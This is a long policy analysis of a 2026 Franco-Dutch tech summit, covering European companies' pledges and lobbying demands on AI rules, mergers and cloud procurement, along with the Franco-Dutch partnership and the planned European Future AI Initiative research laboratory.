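Journalists described the same promises with verbs of different strength. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) uses "agree" in the headline and "pledging" in the summary. Hürriyet Daily News wrote that the companies "are committing" to the chip design centres, while Yehaiten wrote only that they plan them. These reports all trace back to the Élysée's announcement, so the differences in wording matter little. An enforceable commitment would normally set out who delivers what, by when, who pays, and what happens if someone drops out. None of these reports mentions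 such terms for any of the four projects.

The Paris Call is unlikely to fill the gap. The Élysée published it as a press release, in which the section "Industrial projects show both the opportunity and the challenge" is followed by one called "Conditions for success". This order suggests that the projects serve as examples in an argument addressed to governments. Companies that don't carry out their projects could also say later that governments had not met the conditions. A public pledge beside a president and a prime minister does put some pressure on a company, but a court probably wouldn't order BMW to open a chip design centre because of one.

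The table sorts the projects and the related deals by how firm they are. "Intention" means that no contract or sum is public.

| Item | Companies | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced at the summit** | | | |
| Computing capacity | Mistral, ASML | Purpose only | Intention |
| Chip design centres | BMW, Siemens, Airbus, ASML | Purpose and industries | Intention |
| Low-emission aircraft | Airbus, Mistral | Stages of work | Intention |
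| Vehicle design and safety models | BMW, Mistral, Siemens | Areas of use | Intention, building on a contract |
| About 30 further projects | 80 companies | Over 3 billion euros in total | Stated investment, source of money unknown |
| **Agreed earlier** | | | |
| European Compute Units | Mistral, ASML and four other customers | About five years, no early exit | Contract, volume and price secret |
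| Defence, space and helicopters | Airbus, Mistral | Five years | Contract, value unknown |
| Crash simulation | BMW, Mistral | Data and purpose | Contract, value unknown |
| Business data system | SAP, Ericsson | Product | Contract, value unknown |
| Sovereign cloud and AI | SAP, Mistral | Purpose | Partnership, terms unknown |
| AI gigafactory | Nokia, Telia and others | Partners | Intention |

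Every contract in the table is older than the pledge and binds its parties whether or not they do anything about the summit. Each contract covers only its own parties, so Siemens, for instance, has no obligations under the May agreement between BMW and Mistral.

Secrecy could explain part of this. Companies often sign contracts without publishing them, and seven of the eight are so large that a 100 million euro deal might not matter enough to their shareholders to require an announcement. The chip design centres would be harder to keep secret. If the four partners set up a jointly controlled company that operates as a business in its own right, EU merger rules would require them to notify the European Commission first, and the Commission publishes such notifications. A shared research programme without a separate company would need no notification and would be much easier to leave.

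## What do the companies want from governments?

The Paris Call has a part on "Conditions for success", but the companies' own conditions are clearest from their appeal of May 2026.

The demands in the May appeal and the Call may differ, since the EU had already acted on some of the May demands by the time the Élysée published the Call. Attending the summit did not make anyone a signatory to the Call. Hürriyet Daily News links the eight companies and the 80 others to projects and names some of the leaders who attended, but this does not show that they endorsed the Call. BMW did not sign the May appeal, so what it wants from governments can only be inferred.

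In the full text that Ericsson published, the seven asked for simpler digital rules, merger rules that permit "strategic consolidation and scale", and public support for flagship projects that would draw in private money. They also wanted closer links between civilian and military technology, and a common trade policy. They blamed fragmented markets for much of Europe's weakness. The appeal is easy to agree with because it doesn't name any law the companies wanted to change, but that also makes it hard to check against results.

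### Simpler digital rules

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as rating people by their social behaviour, and leaves most others alone. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applicants. Developers of these systems must assess the risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and make sure a person can overrule the system. Developers of general-purpose models, including Mistral, have had separate duties since August 2025.

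Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May that delays the duties by 16 months and extends a lighter regime to companies with up to 750 employees, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. Under the deal, the main duties begin on 2 December 2027. The delay is eight months shorter than the two-year pause that Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other European companies asked for in July 2025. Seven of the eight companies are far too large to qualify for the lighter regime.

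SAP probably gains most from the delay, because it sells software for recruiting and managing staff. The Act matters less to the projects announced at the summit. A model that helps BMW's engineers estimate crash results doesn't rank people or control a car, so it most likely falls outside the high-risk category. AI inside a finished car or aircraft is more sensitive, but the EU applies the Act's requirements to it mainly through existing vehicle and aviation laws.

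The May appeal also calls for "preserving the contractual freedom needed to create data spaces", which is almost certainly about a second law, the Data Act. Since September 2025, the owner of a connected machine has had the right to the data the machine produces and can have the manufacturer send it to another company. A factory could send data from its Siemens equipment to an independent repair firm. Manufacturers can protect trade secrets, and the recipient may not use the data to build a competing machine, but the manufacturer can no longer keep the data to itself by contract. In a newspaper interview in July 2025, Roland Busch of Siemens called the Data Act "toxic" for new digital business models. The factory and the repair firm would disagree. This demand is partly a dispute between European companies over who profits from industrial data, so "simplification" is too favourable a description.

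The Commission's plans to cut red tape go well beyond AI. Von der Leyen (2026), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*, told French employers in August that 12 omnibus packages would save companies around 17 billion euros a year, and that the EU had agreed on six of them, worth 6 billion. The full 17 billion is about 0.1% of the EU's GDP. Besides creating paperwork, rules can delay products or put companies off developing them. The case that simpler rules will transform Europe's position depends on these effects, which are harder to measure.

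More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the omnibus plans in November 2025, arguing that they would weaken people's rights. The delay could harm people. For example, someone whom a faulty program screens out of a job in the spring of 2027 will have to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws. Those laws do protect applicants, but mostly after the damage is done, and only if they find out why they were rejected. The AI Act was meant to make developers look for such faults beforehand.

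The companies' best reply is that the technical standards were late. These standards turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests that an engineer can run, and without them a company has to guess what will satisfy a regulator. This justifies a delay but not permanently weaker duties, and the appeal doesn't distinguish between the two.

Smaller technology companies share the complaint about complexity, but many want to keep the rules that restrain their largest competitors. France Digitale's *Joint Statement in Digital Strategic Autonomy by European Tech Organisations* (2025) called for a more coherent rulebook. It also warned against weakening the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms deal with illegal content, or the Digital Markets Act, which stops a handful of very large platforms, most of them American, from favouring their own services. A start-up that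 sells through Apple's app store has good reason to want the Digital Markets Act enforced.

It is hard to tell how much the Tech Creators influenced the AI deal. They met von der Leyen in late April, and the deal came within about two weeks. But the Commission had made its proposal five months before that meeting, and Germany was independently pressing for lighter rules, as The Next Web acknowledged. The group's continuing access is a better-founded worry. Fouquet, Faury, Mensch and Börje Ekholm of Ericsson met von der Leyen to press for fewer rules and easier mergers, as part of what has become a permanent dialogue. Von der Leyen also chose Siemens's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as the EU's unpaid special envoy for industrial AI. Centre-left members of the European Parliament and watchdog groups objected. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Snabe holds shares in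 the American AI company C3.ai and sits on the board of Temasek, a Singaporean investor in Nvidia and Amazon. The Commission doesn't consider his Siemens role a conflict of interest, and Fouquet complained that Snabe was being accused in return for helping. The Commission does need people who know how factories work, but Siemens also has a large stake in the advice.

### Mergers and larger companies

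Five days after the summit, the companies got new EU merger guidelines. A company that wants to buy a large rival in the EU has to notify the Commission, which can block the deal if it would "significantly impede effective competition". That test, from the Merger Regulation of 2004, remains in force. The new guidelines, which the Commission adopted on 7 December, set out how it applies the test. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and cover mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026).

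The 2004 guidelines start from market shares. A common measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. Four companies with 25% each give an index of 2,500. If two merge, the shares become 50, 25 and 25, and the index rises by 1,250 to 3,750. In a market that concentrated, the guidelines treat a rise of less than 150 as normally harmless, so this merger would get a close look. The companies can argue that it would bring benefits such as lower costs, but they have to show that customers will share in those benefits.

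The new guidelines make it easier for companies to use that argument. They explain when greater size can help competition and let companies cite benefits from innovation and investment that take longer to appear. Resilience, roughly the ability to keep supplying customers in a crisis, can also count as a benefit. An "Innovation Shield" reassures companies about harmless mergers that involve research projects or start-ups. For the first time, the guidelines also cover "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival's unfinished product to shut it down.

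Journalists disagreed about the direction of the new EU merger guidelines. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) and El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026) reported a relaxation, while The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) stressed the new scrutiny. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the reform was no "blank cheque" for monopolies. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May had called the spring draft a recalibration rather than a revolution. That is probably true of the final version too, because the legal test is the same and companies can still challenge decisions in court. Connect Europe's *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe's competitiveness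 ambitions into economic reality* (2026), a statement from the large telecoms operators, welcomed the text but said the "real test" would be the decisions made under it.

Siemens, one of the eight, has a well-known grievance against the Commission, which in 2019 blocked it from combining its train business with that of Alstom, its French rival. The two companies argued that they needed to be larger to compete with China's state-owned train maker. The Commission replied that the Chinese company had hardly any sales in Europe, whereas European railways would immediately lose a supplier of signalling and high-speed trains. The French and German governments were furious. The new guidelines would give Siemens more arguments in such a case, but the railways would still lose a supplier.

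Blocked deals like this are rare. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions. The approval rate somewhat understates the effect of the rules, since companies drop deals that their lawyers expect to fail. Still, such a high rate makes it difficult to blame merger control for the general shortage of large European technology companies.

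Ekholm's example was telecoms. According to The Next Web, China's operators have about 450 million customers each, while Europe's market is split among more than 100 companies that average five million. This comparison makes Europe's market look more fragmented than it is for customers, who can choose only among the operators in their own country, usually three or four. The dispute is about mergers within a country. A merger between a Portuguese and a German operator would leave customers with as many choices as before, so the Commission has little reason to oppose it.

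Economists have good evidence on mergers between mobile operators. Christos Genakos, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven studied mobile markets in 33 countries from 2002 to 2014. They estimated that a typical merger from four operators to three raises customers' bills by about 16% compared with no merger, and that each remaining operator invests about 19% more. If each of the four had invested 100, total investment would still fall from 400 to 357, though the study found no clear change across the industry as a whole. The industry can answer that three good networks may be better than four mediocre ones, since the fourth partly duplicates the others, and that 5G has since made networks more expensive to build. Both points have some force, but neither shows that customers gain enough to make up for the higher bills.

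*Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, claims more broadly that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the gap between a company's prices and its costs. Many individual mergers may still be good, but the Commission already approves nearly all the harmless ones, so the extra deals that looser rules would allow are likely to be worse than average.

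The Commission hired the consultancy Oxera to study how mergers affect innovation. In *Conflict of Interest*, Bank (2026) objected to this choice because Oxera also advises companies on mergers. That is a reason to want other economists to check the study, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

If the Commission accepts future investment as a benefit of a merger, it ought to make the companies commit to that investment. In 2024 the British competition authority let Vodafone and Three merge on condition that they carried out an £11 billion network upgrade over eight years and capped some prices for three years. Competition authorities are also seeking more power over smaller deals. In June, Autorité de la concurrence's *Joint Statement by the European Competition Network* (2026) backed "call-in" mechanisms, which let national authorities examine selected mergers that might harm competition.

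The companies' demands are in tension in the market for mobile network equipment. If European governments use only "trusted technology" and exclude Huawei, mobile operators will buy mostly from Ericsson and Nokia, with Samsung as a smaller third choice. Excluding the main foreign competitor makes it more important to keep Ericsson and Nokia separate, though nobody has proposed merging them.

### A company form for the whole EU

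A start-up that expands from France to Poland and Spain today deals with three systems of company law. The EU has 27 such systems and more than 60 types of company. The Commission has proposed adding an optional one, EU Inc. In August von der Leyen promised that founders could set up an EU Inc. online within 48 hours, for less than 100 euros and with no minimum capital.

The EU already has a company form, the Societas Europaea, which Airbus and SAP use. It requires capital of at least 120,000 euros and leaves so much to national law that few young companies use it. Large companies can afford lawyers in every country, so the eight would gain little directly from EU Inc. It might help their start-up suppliers a lot, especially if investors could use the same standard documents everywhere.

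EU Inc could fail as its predecessor did. Tech.eu's *EU–INC calls on von der Leyen to withdraw and re-table EU Inc* (2026) reports that in November the start-up campaign EU–INC asked von der Leyen to withdraw the proposal and start again. Founders want the law, but they feared that the EU would adopt a watered-down version of the proposal under negotiation. Tech.eu's *€100B in company value, one shared ambition* (2026) reports that more than 35 technology leaders called for EU Inc, regulatory reform and more capital on the same day. Trade unions fear that companies will use the new form to escape national rules on worker representation. If governments add national exceptions to satisfy the unions, they will bring back some of the variation that founders want to get rid of.

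Company law is only one of the barriers between EU countries. Von der Leyen compared the remaining ones to tariffs of 45% on goods and 110% on services, close to figures that the International Monetary Fund published in 2024. Economists get such numbers by comparing trade between countries with trade inside them and calculating the tariff that would explain the difference. Part of that difference comes from language and habit. A Finnish company may prefer a Finnish accountant, for example, and no EU law will change that. The figures therefore overstate what legislation can achieve.

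DIGITALEUROPE's *The European CEO AI and critical tech declaration*, which Christian Klein of SAP and Justin Hotard of Nokia signed, states that no EU company worth over 100 billion euros "has been founded in the past 50 years". This is wrong as written, because ASML was founded in 1984 and is worth several times that amount. The claim comes from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which referred to companies set up "from scratch". That excludes ASML, which began as a joint venture between Philips and ASM International, but the declaration left out the condition. ASML's history suggests that large companies can be good at starting new ones, which is a different lesson from the usual one about red tape.

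### Cloud, chips and public purchasing

The Tech Sovereignty Package, which combines the Commission's proposals on cloud computing, AI and chips, is the least settled of these reforms. Parliament had called for a comprehensive industrial policy to reduce dependence on foreign digital suppliers in a January resolution, and the Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026). Mensch considered the cloud and AI proposal a step in the right direction but too slow, and said that in two years "it might already be too late". EU laws of this size usually take at least a year and a half to negotiate. In September, France and the Netherlands were still setting out what the package should contain, including "predictable European demand", according to the Government of the Netherlands.

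The EU's current chip law, the Chips Act of 2023, made it easier for governments to subsidise new factories. It set a target for Europe to have 20% of the world market by 2030, but EU auditors predicted in 2025 that the share would reach only 11.7%. The summit's chip design centres would benefit if a revised law did more to support design.

For cloud services, the important question is what counts as European. Public bodies in the EU must treat bidders equally, including those from countries that have a procurement agreement with the EU, such as the United States. An American cloud company can also bid through a subsidiary in Ireland. A preference for European suppliers therefore needs a test of ownership or control. France has such a test for cloud providers that handle its most sensitive data. No single non-European shareholder may hold more than 24% of the provider, and together they may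 hold no more than 39%. If the EU copied that rule, Mistral might have trouble meeting it because it has raised so much money from American and Asian investors.

Buying European can also cost more. Matilde Bombardini and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the US government's "Buy American" rules cost about $110,000 to $140,000 for each job they created. That study covers goods, and cloud services may differ. European companies often charge less than Amazon for basic servers, but customers face the extra expense of moving and of replacing services the European supplier doesn't offer.

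An example with invented numbers shows when switching to a European supplier is worth the expense. Suppose a ministry pays an American supplier 10 million euros a year, a European one would charge 15% more, and the move would cost 5 million. Over five years, switching would cost an extra 12.5 million. If a sudden loss of service would cost 200 million, switching pays off once the chance of a cut-off over those five years exceeds about 6%. If the loss would cost only 10 million, switching would not pay off even if the cut-off were certain. The case for buying European is therefore strong for tax records or hospital systems and weak for a museum's website.

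The companies would add that a reliable first customer helps a supplier grow and lower its prices. Their best example is Airbus. European governments supported it through decades of losses, and airlines everywhere now benefit from its competition with Boeing. But other state-backed champions failed, such as the French computer maker Bull, which needed repeated rescues. A preference with an end date would limit the cost to governments if a supplier never becomes competitive.

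Foreign governments may also retaliate. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies in response to EU digital rules and named Mistral, SAP and Siemens among the possible targets.

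## Why did France and the Netherlands host the summit together?

By hosting the summit, the French and Dutch governments carried out a plan they had published three months earlier. On 2 September 2026, Macron toured ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven, with Jetten and Christophe Fouquet, as IO+'s *Macron tours ASML as Europe chases chip sovereignty* (2026) reported. The same day, the two governments released a joint paper, *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue: Europe will bridge the tech gap*, offering to extend their cooperation to the European level with the Commission, other EU countries and the Tech Creators. The summit date was convenient because Dutch ministers were already coming to Paris on 2 December for a government seminar.

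The two countries have complementary strengths. The Netherlands has ASML, the chipmaker NXP, quantum research in Delft and a cluster of photonics companies around Eindhoven. France has Mistral, in which ASML already owns a stake, and plenty of electricity. French net power exports were about 90 terawatt-hours in 2025. A 1-gigawatt data centre running nonstop uses almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, so the surplus could in theory supply ten of them, though it isn't always available when a data centre needs it. In the Netherlands, thousands of businesses are waiting for a grid connection.

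France and the Netherlands have different political reasons. France has wanted an EU industrial policy for decades and has often failed to persuade the northern, free-trading countries. Dutch support makes the idea look less like a French project. The Netherlands has 18 million people and a company that both the US and Chinese governments care about, so it needs larger allies.

### The paper of 2 September

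The governments start from the chain of dependence that runs from frontier models down through compute and chips to machines and minerals. They claim a European lead in the machines that print chips and a strong position in AI built into products. In the text that the Dutch government published, they make six main proposals:

- They want to "double down" on European action to develop frontier AI models and secure access to them. They set no budget or target, and planned to discuss the subject at a special meeting of EU leaders on AI and with the EU's envoy for industrial AI.
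- They want "predictable European demand", and so support "targeted and proportionate European content criteria" in public purchasing and subsidies for digital technology.
- They call for a "more risk-based supply policy" but don't define it. It probably means judging suppliers by how much damage a cut-off or foreign interference could do.
- They want strong protection for sensitive data in the cloud against foreign laws that reach into Europe. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are in Europe.
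- They want the EU's coming Quantum Act to coordinate national work on quantum technology and photonics, so that countries build parts that fit together. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. Photonic chips carry data with light, which can save energy.
- They want funding to continue all the way from the laboratory to the factory, through private capital, national support and EU funds. One of these is a "possible future" equity fund, which the Commission proposed in November as the 50-billion-euro Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF).

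The content criteria are the most consequential of these proposals, and their details could easily defeat their purpose. Suppose a public laboratory buys an AI server for 300,000 euros, of which the Nvidia chips inside account for 200,000. At most a third of the server's value can be European, so a rule that required half would exclude it, along with nearly every other server suitable for training large models. If the rule did not count the chips, European suppliers could compete for the remaining 100,000 euros, but the laboratory would depend on Nvidia as much as before. The words "targeted and proportionate" suggest that the governments saw this problem, but they did not choose between the two versions of the rule.

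They also divided the work between themselves and the companies. Industry is to "take the lead in identifying concrete strategic projects", while governments and the Commission remove barriers. The December summit followed this division closely. The governments said they wanted investment commitments and "bankable projects", meaning projects sound enough for a bank to finance. None of the eight companies' four joint projects has publicly met that standard yet.

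Three weeks after the paper, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two aims can coexist, and a continent with its own frontier models would have more say over how the world tests them, but a European laboratory trying to catch up would also have to pass the tests.

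### European preference and joint spending

The paper is closer to the French position in an old disagreement between French and Dutch governments. French governments have long favoured European preference, rules that give European products an advantage in public purchasing and subsidies. They have also pressed for more joint spending funded by joint EU debt. Dutch governments have usually defended open trade and small budgets.

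The difference makes sense given the two economies. Dutch exports are worth more than 80% of GDP, although many are foreign goods that only pass through Rotterdam. In France the figure is about a third, so a trade war would hurt the Netherlands more. French public debt is above 110% of GDP, and Dutch debt is around 45%. In 2025 the Netherlands could borrow at lower interest rates than the EU, while France paid higher rates, so joint borrowing would reduce France's interest costs and raise the Netherlands'.

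The sharpest clash came in 2020, when France and Germany proposed 500 billion euros in EU grants to help countries recover from the pandemic. The Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden wanted loans instead. After four days of talks, EU leaders settled on 390 billion in grants and 360 billion in loans. France and the Netherlands still disagree on trade. In January 2026 France voted against the EU's agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, and the Netherlands voted for it.

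### How far the Dutch have moved

The Dutch shift began before Jetten took office. In 2021 the Netherlands and Spain published a paper that supported strategic autonomy, roughly the ability to act without depending on others, provided the economy stayed open. The French Foreign Ministry later wrote, on an undated page titled *Political and economic relations*, that the Netherlands had "moved closer to the French line" on strategic autonomy while still favouring open trade. The ministry is not a neutral source on which country moved towards the other. The latest event on the page is Macron's state visit of April 2023, when Mark Rutte was prime minister, so the ministry had probably noticed the change well before 2026.

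The two governments and the main employers' federations of both countries signed an innovation pact during that visit. The Dutch government's *Joint declaration government consultations Netherlands France* (2023) lists semiconductors, quantum technology, cleaner industry, food and transport as areas for joint work. The pact covered research and business cooperation, which a free-trading government could accept easily. European content criteria are a bigger step because they put foreign suppliers at a disadvantage.

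The change in the Dutch position is even clearer on cloud services. In 2022 the Netherlands was among the countries that questioned a French-backed plan to make cloud providers prove their independence from foreign law before they could get the highest EU security certificate. In September 2026 it and France asked for an "ambitious and protective" framework against the risk of exposure to foreign law. The Dutch parliament had been pushing in this direction since at least March 2025, when it passed a series of motions to reduce the government's reliance on American cloud companies.

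There is much less sign that the Dutch moved towards the French position on funding. The governments support the European Competitiveness Fund, a large fund that the Commission wants to include in the next EU budget, but they don't say how big it should be or mention joint borrowing. This is what one would expect if the Dutch had accepted much of the French industrial programme but not the French way of paying for it.

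### The pressure on ASML

ASML is probably the strongest reason for the Dutch shift. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to restrict what the company sells to China. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines there, because the Dutch government would not license the export. In 2023 the government began requiring licences for some older machines too, and in 2024 it added more models. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025.

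In each of these cases the Dutch government made the final decision, even if under pressure. Under the MATCH Act, the US Congress would set the limits instead. According to Dagblad010, the bill is almost certain to pass as long as it stays attached to the American defence budget. The act would also harm France, which has a sizeable chip industry.

Speaking beside Macron on 2 December, Jetten called the bill unwise and argued that the United States and Europe need each other. He said that existing agreements already deal with American worries about exports of advanced technology. His government has long maintained that Dutch export controls are among the strictest in Europe. He said of the summit that "today we are taking steps to strengthen our economic foundation". Nieuws.nl's *Jetten* (2026) reported that he had gone further in Eindhoven in September, saying that the EU must itself become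 a tech giant. Jetten seems to want a stronger Europe that can bargain with Washington, and he has shown little interest in a break with it.

Other events also gave the two governments reasons to work together. In January 2026 Donald Trump threatened the Netherlands, France and six other European countries with tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. Geert Wilders's anti-EU Party for Freedom had left the Dutch government in June 2025, and Jetten's D66 is among the most pro-European parties in the country. Table.Media's *New government coalition in The Hague* (2026) described the new coalition's plans for much closer EU defence cooperation and a European sanctions authority. A different prime minister would have faced the same American pressure but might have been slower to turn to Paris.

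### What the seminar agreed besides AI

Technology was only part of the government seminar, the third of its kind after meetings in Paris in 2022 and the Netherlands in 2023. The joint declaration has eleven chapters, on subjects ranging from the Middle East and international justice to organised crime and culture. Both governments promised to support Ukraine for as long as necessary and welcomed a proposed EU instrument for coordinating that support, according to the Élysée.

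The most striking result was cooperation on nuclear deterrence. In March 2026 Macron offered European partners closer cooperation on France's nuclear deterrent, under the name "forward deterrence". Eight countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, initially joined, according to Xinhua's *France, Netherlands agree on bilateral cooperation framework for nuclear deterrence* (2026). DutchNews.nl's *Coalition parties “open to talks” on French nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that all three Dutch coalition parties were open to talks from the start. In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Dobbe over de nucleaire samenwerking*, the Dutch defence minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), told parliament that a Franco-Dutch steering group had met for the first time by mid-November.

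On 2 December, Macron and Jetten agreed on a framework for holding regular talks and finding ways for their armed forces to work together. France's nuclear forces remain independent, and the Netherlands still provides aircraft that can carry American bombs as part of NATO's nuclear mission (Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas annoncent le renforcement de leur coopération* (2026)).

The Dutch government is discussing nuclear deterrence with France, which suggests that it takes the partnership seriously and that the summit was more than publicity. But it has kept its American ties while adding French ones, and it will probably also keep using American chips and cloud services while working with France on technology.

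### Why Germany did not co-host

Germany would have been an obvious co-host. BMW, SAP and Siemens are German, and the German state owns about 11% of Airbus. Six months earlier, France and Germany had also jointly called for European sovereignty in AI at VivaTech, an annual technology fair in Paris, arguing that Europe had to build it now. They made the appeal a week after the United States suspended access to Anthropic's latest models, as Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reported.

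The Franco-German partnership is in some ways further along than the Franco-Dutch one. The German government (2026) published a declaration on 17 July in which France and Germany agreed on a roadmap for SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough inventions, and a similar agency that France plans to set up. The two agencies are to run joint competitions, while the Franco-Dutch paper has no comparable institution behind it. France and Germany also signed a declaration of intent on fusion energy. In defence, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, jointly chair a nuclear steering group, according to the German government (2026).

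Neither the French nor the German government seems to have explained publicly why Germany did not co-host. The most likely explanation is that the summit followed from the September paper, Jetten was in Paris for the seminar, and France had already held a large meeting on digital sovereignty with Germany in Berlin in November 2025. Germany sent representatives to the December summit. A quarrel is possible, but the July agreements make it less likely.

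France and the Netherlands will need Germany's vote, whoever hosts the meetings. Most EU laws on technology require the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the EU's population. France has about 15% of the population, the Netherlands 4% and Germany almost 19%. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population, so the three could do it with any fourth country. To pass a law, the three would need at least 12 others.

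### Macron's last months and Jetten's minority

The September paper and the December declaration are political texts, and a new French president could ignore both. Macron leaves office in May 2027. His party has had no majority in the National Assembly since 2022, so he can't easily put his promises into law before then. The far-right National Rally, which led the polls for the presidential election throughout 2025, wants France to pay less into the EU budget. A president from that party might well drop the shared funds but keep the preference for European products, which is the part of the French programme the Dutch like least.

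Jetten will probably be in office longer, but he leads a minority government. The Dutch government's *2026-2030 Coalition agreement* (2026) binds D66, the conservative-liberal VVD and the Christian Democratic CDA. Together they won 66 of the 150 seats in the October 2025 election, so they need at least ten votes from other parties for every law and budget. The coalition also lacks a majority in the Senate, which the provinces will elect again in spring 2027.

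The partnership's hardest test is likely to be the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which would pay for the European Competitiveness Fund. Every member state can veto the budget. Jetten would have to defend a larger Dutch contribution in a parliament he doesn't control, and his coalition partner, the VVD, has traditionally been one of the parties most opposed to paying more.

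## What is the European Future AI Initiative?

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission to build a non-profit research laboratory that shares its results openly. The laboratory would take on projects that the Élysée called "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and that need more computing power and engineering than universities have. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The initiative has funding, whereas the September paper by France and the Netherlands set no budget for developing frontier AI in Europe.

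EFAI is separate from the eight companies' pledge. It could even be awkward for Mistral, because both recruit from the same small pool of AI researchers.

### Legal form, leadership and staff

The founders want to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of legal body that the EU created in 2022 to let several countries run a digital project together. At least three member states must apply, and the Commission must approve the statutes. An assembly of the members decides on the budget and appoints a director. Companies can join if the statutes allow it, but the member states must hold a majority of the votes, however much the companies pay. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that its programmes help to fund.

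These rules matter because private partners have promised most of the money. If the consortium runs the laboratory directly, those partners could pay more than all seven governments together and still lose every vote. They might have more say if the founders put the laboratory in a separate non-profit company and used the consortium mainly to allocate computing time.

The site, the director and the size of the staff are harder to establish than the budget. The consortium's registered seat has to be in one of its member countries, so it can't be in Brussels unless Belgium joins. An earlier consortium of this kind, for language technology, has its seat in Villers-Cotterêts, a small town north-east of Paris. EFAI's researchers needn't work where the seat is, and EFAI will presumably want most of its staff in a city where AI researchers already live.

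Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The choice of director will matter more than who sits on the committee. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, discussed an earlier version of the idea in an undated paper, *Frontier AI initiative*. The paper recommended leaders who have built a research institute quickly and can keep politicians on their side, and gave Matt Clifford, who helped to found the UK's AI Safety Institute, as a model.

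EFAI's private partners have promised 800 million euros over five years, or 160 million a year. If half of that went on staff, at 250,000 euros per person including taxes and overheads, EFAI could employ about 320 people, which would make it a big laboratory by European academic standards. It still couldn't compete on pay for the most sought-after researchers, some of whom Meta offered packages worth more than 100 million dollars in 2025. It would have to attract people by offering freedom, computing power and the right to publish.

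A start in the second quarter of 2027 leaves four to seven months to get the consortium approved, find a director and make the first hires. That would be quick for a body that needs seven governments to agree.

### Three figures that are easy to mix up

Reports about EFAI mention 800 million euros, more than 1 billion euros and 100 million GPU-hours a year. All three figures come from the Élysée's press release, but they differ in who is contributing, what they are contributing and how firmly they have committed to it.

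The 800 million is an "initial seed commitment" from the founding private partners, including Schwarz Digits and AMD. The founders say the first phase will provide more than 1 billion in total. Participating countries plan to contribute the GPU-hours from public computers for five years.

The billion most likely includes the 800 million and at least 200 million in other money, probably public, with the computing time on top. The founders may instead have reached a billion by valuing the computing time at 200 million euros, but the countries plan to provide 500 million GPU-hours over the five years, which would put each hour at only 40 cents. Renting a GPU suitable for training large models typically costs 2 euros an hour or more. At 2 euros, the computing time alone would be worth a billion, and the whole package about 2 billion.

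Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that the seven countries are pooling more than a billion euros, but most of that money is private. The governments' largest contribution is computing time, which they have only planned so far.

Both named partners have commercial reasons to join. AMD wants researchers to write software that runs well on its chips, because most AI developers have built their tools around Nvidia's. It is also supplying public supercomputers in two of EFAI's founding countries. *LUMI AI Factory* (Rißka) describes a 387.8 million euro machine in Finland, due to start work in 2027, as AMD's second large European order after one in France. The Finnish machine is a model from the French company Bull. *Bull and Schwarz Digits are teaming up to create a “Franco-German foundation”* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies announced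 plans in November for an "independent" European AI and cloud infrastructure. EFAI's researchers could well work on hardware from their own funders and those funders' partners. That is acceptable, provided the laboratory can choose other chips when they suit the research better.

### How much computing power 100 million GPU-hours is

A year has 8,760 hours, so providing 100 million GPU-hours in a year takes about 11,400 GPUs running nonstop. In practice, GPUs break down and sit idle between jobs. If they are busy 80% of the time, EFAI needs about 14,300.

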